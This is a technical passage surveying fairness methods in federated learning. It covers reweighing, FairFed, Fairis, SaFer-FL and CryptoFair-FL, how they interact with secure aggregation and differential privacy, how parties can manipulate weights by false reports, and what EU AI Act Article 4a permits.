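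Global reweighing requires all parties to use the same attribute. So does FairFed, because it compares each party's gap with the federation's gap on that attribute. Local reweighing lets each party choose its own attribute, but the parties still share a model. Suppose half of otherwise identical parties reweigh by sex and half by race, and weighting by one attribute doesn't change the gap on the other. Each gap in the labels then shrinks by only half. Heilmann and colleagues criticise current methods for usually correcting a single two-valued attribute and ignoring conflicts between parties.

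The simplest alternative is to separate training from correction. In Zhou and Goel's framework, the parties train a model together with FedAvg, and each party then corrects its own copy. Each party can choose its own attribute and fairness measure, or make no correction. It can correct its copy either by retraining only the last layer with a penalty for unfairness, or by randomly changing some predictions without changing the model, with a separate probability for each combination of group and prediction.

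In the invented income test, the second method achieves equalized odds by randomly changing some predictions. With the probabilities that cause the fewest errors, it changes about 24% of the men's "yes" predictions to "no" and about 7% of the women's "no" predictions to "yes". Both sexes then have a false positive rate of 0.11 and a true positive rate of 0.53, which is 17 points lower than before for men and three points higher for women. Accuracy falls from 82.5% to 78%. Because the changes are random, two people with identical records may get different decisions.

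Zhou and Goel tested both methods on COMPAS, using only Black and white defendants. Retraining the last layer brought the average local gap close to zero in the two most uneven divisions, and changing the predictions worked best in the more even ones. FairFed's results varied much more between runs. Every party in each test corrected for the same attribute, so the experiments don't test the framework's main advantage, which is that parties with different aims can still train together.

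Other proposals build the differences into training:

- **A model for each party.** In a study of hospital records that Salazar and colleagues review, personalized models were fairer on average than standalone ones, but they sometimes increased unfairness at hospitals that had little to begin with.
- **A model for each cluster of parties.** Parties with the same aim could train together. But clusters have fewer records than the whole federation, which makes the small groups smaller still. Salazar and colleagues also report that clustering without an explicit fairness goal did little for equalized odds.
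- **Features that reveal less about the sensitive attribute.** Chang and Shokri suggest learning such features, which could in principle cover several attributes at once. The closest test is discouraging: in Yu and colleagues' comparison, a method that makes the input data less dependent on race widened the equalized odds gap from 0.340 to 0.364.
- **Explicit tradeoffs between attributes.** Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Group Fairness with Multiple Sensitive Attributes in Federated Foundation Models*, balance several attributes at once and use causal analysis to estimate how fairness on one affects fairness on another.

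Training together and correcting locally is the most practical choice for a party with enough people from each group it wants to protect. A party with only ten people from a group cannot estimate a good correction or check whether it worked. It has to rely on the other parties' records of that group, so those parties must be willing to correct for the same attribute.

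## What parties must reveal, and how weights can be manipulated

A party with few people from some group depends on the other parties' records. If the weights are global or change during training, it also depends on what those parties report. The table lists what each method needs besides the models that parties already send under FedAvg.

| Method | What leaves the party | How often |
|---|---|---|
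| Local reweighing | Nothing extra | – |
| Global reweighing | Number of people with each combination of group and label | Once, before training |
| FedFB | Its contribution to the gap, calculated from group losses | Every round |
| FedMinMax | The average loss of each group | Every round |
| FairFed | Its contribution to the global gap, and its distance from that gap | Every round |
| Fairis | The gap on its own records | Every round |

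Local reweighing reveals the least, but the models can still leak information. In a membership inference attack, for example, an attacker uses a model to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

Counts can be revealing too. If a bank reports one high-earning Black woman, anyone who knows that a particular customer is the bank's only Black woman learns her income bracket. Large counts can also reveal information when they change. If the number of high-earning women rises from 60 to 61 just after one woman opens an account, the server can guess that she is a high earner.

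### Adding up numbers without seeing them

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the parties' numbers without learning the numbers themselves. In a simple version, each pair of parties agrees on a secret random number, then one party adds it to its report and the other subtracts it. Suppose three banks have 60, 200 and 40 high-earning women, and the secret numbers are 512 for Banks 1 and 2, 87 for Banks 1 and 3, and 301 for Banks 2 and 3.

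- Bank 1 sends 60 + 512 + 87 = 659.
- Bank 2 sends 200 − 512 + 301 = −11.
- Bank 3 sends 40 − 87 − 301 = −348.

The secret numbers cancel, and the server gets the correct total of 300.

*Enforcing Fairness in Private Federated Learning* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Granqvist and colleagues, 2021) stresses that secure aggregation can only compute sums. Sums are enough for global reweighing, because its weights depend only on total counts. Fairis needs each party's separate gap, so it would require a more complex protocol.

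A sum can still reveal a single party's count. If there are only two parties, each can subtract its own count from the total to get the other's. El Bacha, Akram and colleagues point out in *Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2026) that the server can also compare rounds with different participants. If the total number of high-earning women falls from 300 to 240 when Bank 1 is absent, Bank 1 has 60 of them.

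### Noise and small groups

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a released result. Let $m$ be a procedure that adds random noise to its output, and let $d$ and $d'$ be two data sets that differ only in one person's data. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs $G$,

$$\Pr[m(d) \in G] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[m(d') \in G].$$

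A weaker version adds a small number $\delta$ to the right-hand side. With $\varepsilon = 1.4$, one person's data can make an output at most 4.1 times as likely. The limit is 1.5 times with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and 1.01 times with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ therefore gives stronger privacy but requires more noise. The noise usually added to a count has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$, which is about 1, 3.5 and 141 for these three values.

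The amount of noise does not depend on the count, so it distorts small groups' counts most. Noise of 3.5 changes a count of 1,000 by 0.35% but a count of four by almost 90%. Because the reweighing formula divides by the count, the weight of those four people becomes nearly arbitrary. If the noisy count is zero or negative, the formula gives no valid weight.

Pooling counts helps, but the noise also adds up. If 50 parties each add noise of 3.5, the total has noise of about 25. El Bacha and colleagues use a kind of noise that parties can split into small shares, which together add up to the noise of a single party. This works only with secure aggregation, because one share is too small to protect a party's count on its own.

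### Abay and colleagues' privacy test

Abay and colleagues tested global reweighing with noisy counts on the Adult dataset, using eight similar parties and three runs for each $\varepsilon$. The last column below shows the estimated noise in the total number of high-earning women (about 1,400) if each party added standard noise.

| $\varepsilon$ | Equal opportunity difference | Standard deviation between runs | Estimated noise in the total count |
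|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3 |
| 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.09 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 400 |

They conclude that the method works with $\varepsilon$ as low as 0.4. They rely mainly on the F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate and dropped sharply only below 0.4. The fairness results at 0.4 don't support the conclusion. The average difference of 0.14 favours women and has a standard error of 0.15, so the true average could be zero or more than 0.4. That average also covers three models, with a standard deviation of 0.26. A federation ends up with only one model, which could easily be very unfair.

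Still, the spread at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ is probably mostly ordinary variation between runs, unless Abay and colleagues added far more noise than the standard amount. An error of 10 in 1,400 changes a weight by less than 1%, and the result at 0.2 was better despite twice the noise. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.4 may therefore be workable in a federation with this many records, but three runs are too few to show it. At 0.01, the noise could change the weight of high-earning women by more than a quarter, so the difference of 0.20 may well reflect real harm from the noise.

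In this test, Abay and colleagues added noise to the counts but not to the models, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.4 does not describe the privacy of the whole training process.

### When the models need noise too

The usual way to protect the updates that parties send during training is to clip them, shrinking any that exceed a fixed length, and then add noise to their sum. A model usually fits small groups worse, so their records contribute larger changes, and clipping removes more of their influence.

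Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues measured this on the Adult dataset, using a small network and individual users as the parties. They define the gap as the largest difference between one group's false negative rate (the share of high earners the model misses) and the overall rate.

| Training | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Federated | 0.851 | 0.121 |
| With clipping | 0.844 | 0.169 |
| With clipping and noise | 0.847 | 0.148 |
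| With clipping, noise and a fairness constraint | 0.851 | 0.001 |

Clipping widened the gap by 40% but lowered accuracy by less than a point, so a party that monitored only accuracy would hardly notice the change. The gap was smaller with noise, but that test used 1,000 users per round instead of 200, so the result does not show that noise helps.

The fairness constraint worked well here, but it relies on noisy statistics for each group. On a set of handwritten digits with about 4,000 users, the noise overwhelmed those statistics, and accuracy was 9.3% with the constraint, compared with 80.7% without it. When Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues reduced the noise to the level suitable for 100 times as many users, the constraint cut the gap from 0.157 to 0.074 and lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 90.3%.

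### SaFer-FL

El Bacha and colleagues designed SaFer-FL to calculate record weights without showing any party's counts to the server. The parties use secure aggregation once to add up their counts and then in every round to add up their models. If $C(s,y)$ is the total number of people with group $s$ and label $y$, each of their records gets the weight

$$W(s,y) = \frac{N'}{4\,C(s,y)},$$

where $N'$ is the same for everyone. All four combinations of group and label then have equal total weight, which is a stronger correction than reweighing. In the invented income test, with $N' = 200$, high-earning women get a weight of 2.5, other women 0.63, high-earning men 1.25 and other men 0.83. High earners' share of the total weight rises from 30% to 50%, so the model will probably predict "yes" more often for both sexes.

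In SaFer-FL, each party divides its weighted loss by the sum of its weights, so $N'$ cancels out and cannot affect the model. El Bacha and colleagues nevertheless present their formula for $N'$ as an improvement on PrivFairFL-Pre, an earlier method that needs several non-colluding servers.

The experiments tested logistic regression on two datasets. COMPAS was divided among 20 artificial parties. In MovieLens, 75 users are the parties, and the task is to predict whether someone gives a film more than three stars. The groups are women and men. The equalized odds figures average the gap between the groups in true positive rate and the gap in false positive rate, rather than reporting the larger gap.

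| | MovieLens: accuracy | Equalized odds | Equal opportunity | COMPAS: accuracy | Equalized odds | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 62.4% | 0.141 | 0.091 | 70.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 |
| PrivFairFL-Pre | 58.5% | 0.051 | 0.042 | – | – | – |
| SaFer-FL, no noise | 62.0% | 0.014 | 0.000 | 70.4% | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| SaFer-FL, $\varepsilon = 10$ | 61.2% | 0.032 | 0.020 | 69.4% | 0.023 | 0.035 |
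| SaFer-FL, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 58.8% | 0.042 | 0.001 | 68.0% | 0.043 | 0.070 |

Without noise, the weights cut every gap by at least three-quarters and lower accuracy by only 0.4 points. With strong noise, the MovieLens result means little because about 58% of the ratings are above three stars, so a model that always predicted a high rating would be almost as accurate and have no gap. El Bacha and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between runs.

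The privacy guarantee is also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper claims differential privacy for the whole procedure, but its algorithm adds noise only to the models, and the server receives the exact total counts. It also doesn't say whether $\varepsilon$ applies to one round or to all 300. If it applies to one round, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 adds up to 300 over the whole procedure, which is practically no protection.

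In SaFer-FL, the server's communication and computation grow with the square of the number of parties. This hardly matters for 20 banks but could matter for thousands of phones. The method also needs a trusted dealer to hand out the keys, a server that follows the protocol, and parties that report honestly.

### What verification can establish

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* proposes CryptoFair-FL, a method for checking the global gap without trusting the server or every party. Each party counts its predictions by group, adds noise and encrypts the results. The server can add up the encrypted counts without reading them, and a minimum number of parties must cooperate to decrypt the total. Each party also supplies a zero-knowledge range proof, which shows that its count is between zero and its number of records but reveals nothing else.

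The method checks the arithmetic and rules out impossible values, but it cannot establish that a plausible count is true. A bank with 1,000 customers that claimed 5,000 approvals would fail the range proof, but a bank that approved 60 women and reported 140 would pass.

In a test on intensive-care records divided among 30 simulated hospitals, the method reduced the demographic parity gap between white and non-white patients from 0.231 with FedAvg to 0.031, while accuracy fell from 82.3% to 81.1%. It sent 2.3 times as much data per round as FedAvg, and one fairness check took 13 seconds with ten parties and 187 seconds with 100. The paper gives no table of results for Adult, another of its data sets.

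The paper's limit on the error in the measured gap may also be too low for large federations. The limit grows as the smaller group shrinks, as expected, but it leaves out the number of parties, even though the proof starts from noise whose variance is proportional to that number. With 100 parties, the noise's standard deviation would be ten times as large as with one.

### How parties can gain influence

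When weights depend on what parties report, a party can gain influence by reporting something false. Even in FedAvg, a party can overstate its number of records. It can also exaggerate its loss in methods that give more weight to high losses, or understate its gap in methods that give more weight to small gaps. False counts in global reweighing instead distort the weights of all parties' records. Local reweighing requires no extra report that a party could falsify, but a party can still skip the correction or send a deliberately biased model.

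Privacy makes false reports harder to detect. A server that sees only the sum can't tell which party sent an implausible number.

A party can also gain weight under FairFed without making false reports. FairFed gives more weight to parties whose gap is close to the global gap, so a party can aim for that gap instead of aiming for fairness. Trivedi and colleagues prove that this works under FairFed's formula. In a calculation where two honest parties had fixed gaps of 0.10 and 0.85, a third party that aimed for the global gap held all the weight after four rounds.

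The danger was much smaller in actual training, where gaps change along with the model. On German credit data, the manipulating party's weight rose only from 0.342 to 0.349, and it had to give up about four-fifths of the bias it could otherwise have introduced. On Adult and the Taiwanese credit data, it failed to match the global gap within 16 rounds. The honest parties' average gap limits the bias such a party can keep, so the manipulation is most harmful in a federation that is already unfair.

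### What Fairis guarantees and what it costs

Fairis is Trivedi and colleagues' formula from the section on party weights, which gives less weight to parties with larger gaps. If $F_k$ is the size of party $k$'s gap and $S$ is the sum of the other parties' scores $\eta - F_j$, party $k$'s weight is

$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - F_k}{S + \eta - F_k}.$$

This weight is always positive because $\eta$ is above 1, and it falls as the gap $F_k$ rises if the other gaps stay the same. Trivedi and colleagues prove both properties. They also prove that the combined weight of a colluding minority falls when any member's gap rises. With $\eta = 1.01$ and gaps of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.18, the weights are 0.09, 0.44 and 0.47.

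A party with a small weight could still move the shared model a long way by sending a very large update. The server therefore clips every update to a length of at most $C$, so party $k$, whose weight is $\omega_k$, can move the model by at most $\omega_k C$ in one round. In the example, the most biased party can move it about a quarter as far as it could with equal weights.

The proofs assume that parties report their gaps honestly. If the most biased party in the example falsely reported no gap, its weight would rise from 0.09 to 0.38. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this as the method's most serious limitation. To prevent it, the server needs proof that each party calculated its gap correctly, which verifying the sender's identity doesn't provide. The server also sees every reported gap, so it learns which parties are the most biased.

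One test of Fairis used three parties, one of which deliberately trained a biased model but reported its gap truthfully. The table gives that party's weight, which would be 0.333 if all parties were weighted equally. The figures in brackets show how much its accuracy differed from its accuracy in an attack-free run on the same division of the data.

| Strength of the attack | German credit | Taiwanese credit | Adult |
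|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.324 (0.040) | 0.268 (0.012) | 0.343 (0.057) |
| 0.5 | 0.224 (0.063) | 0.198 (0.005) | 0.335 (0.183) |
| 1 | 0.118 (0.070) | 0.152 (0.038) | 0.336 (0.238) |
| 2 | 0.005 (0.145) | 0.048 (0.111) | 0.183 (0.201) |

Fairis reduces a party's weight only if that party is less fair than the others. On the Taiwanese data, it roughly halved the attacker's weight, even when the attacker's accuracy looked normal. On Adult, the attacker got slightly more than an equal share of the weight in three of the four tests, because the honest parties had even larger fairness gaps on average.

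Giving the attacker less weight did not always reduce the average gap at the honest parties. Under the strongest attack, the gap was smaller with Fairis than with equal weights on the Taiwanese data (0.409 versus 0.542) but larger on Adult (0.510 versus 0.479).

Fairis can also make a federation without attackers less fair. These are the average equal opportunity gaps from the five-party tests mentioned earlier, now including Fairis and equal weights.

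| | German credit | Taiwanese credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.098 | 0.161 | 0.209 |
| Equal weights | 0.252 | 0.304 | 0.194 |
| FairFed | 0.098 | 0.190 | 0.150 |
| Fairis | 0.252 | 0.231 | 0.184 |
| Fairis, multiplied by party size | 0.098 | 0.087 | 0.221 |

On the German data, the gap with Fairis was more than twice as large as with FedAvg. This happened because Fairis ignores party size, since giving every party equal weight produced the same result. Multiplying each weight by the party's number of records fixes this, and the proofs still hold. The smaller differences in the table are not reliable because there were only three runs and their results varied widely.

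### What EU law allows

Every method here except those based only on parties' losses requires data on people's groups, which privacy law may restrict. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. The Act's new Article 4a allows providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to process "special categories of personal data" when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The old rule, Article 10(5), covered only these providers. Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, but does not oblige them to look for bias.

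The annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists racial or ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation among the special categories, but not sex. The article therefore matters for correcting gaps between racial groups, while data on a person's sex falls under the ordinary rules for personal data.

An organisation that uses this permission has to meet all of these conditions:

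- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
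- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The fourth condition fits local reweighing best, since each party uses its customers' race only on its own computers. Article 4a does not mention federated learning or say whether a party may share counts by race. A securely summed count of thousands of people is much easier to defend than a separate report that one party has a single high-earning customer from some group. The deletion rule may be a problem for methods that apply different thresholds to different groups, because they need each applicant's group for as long as the model is in use.
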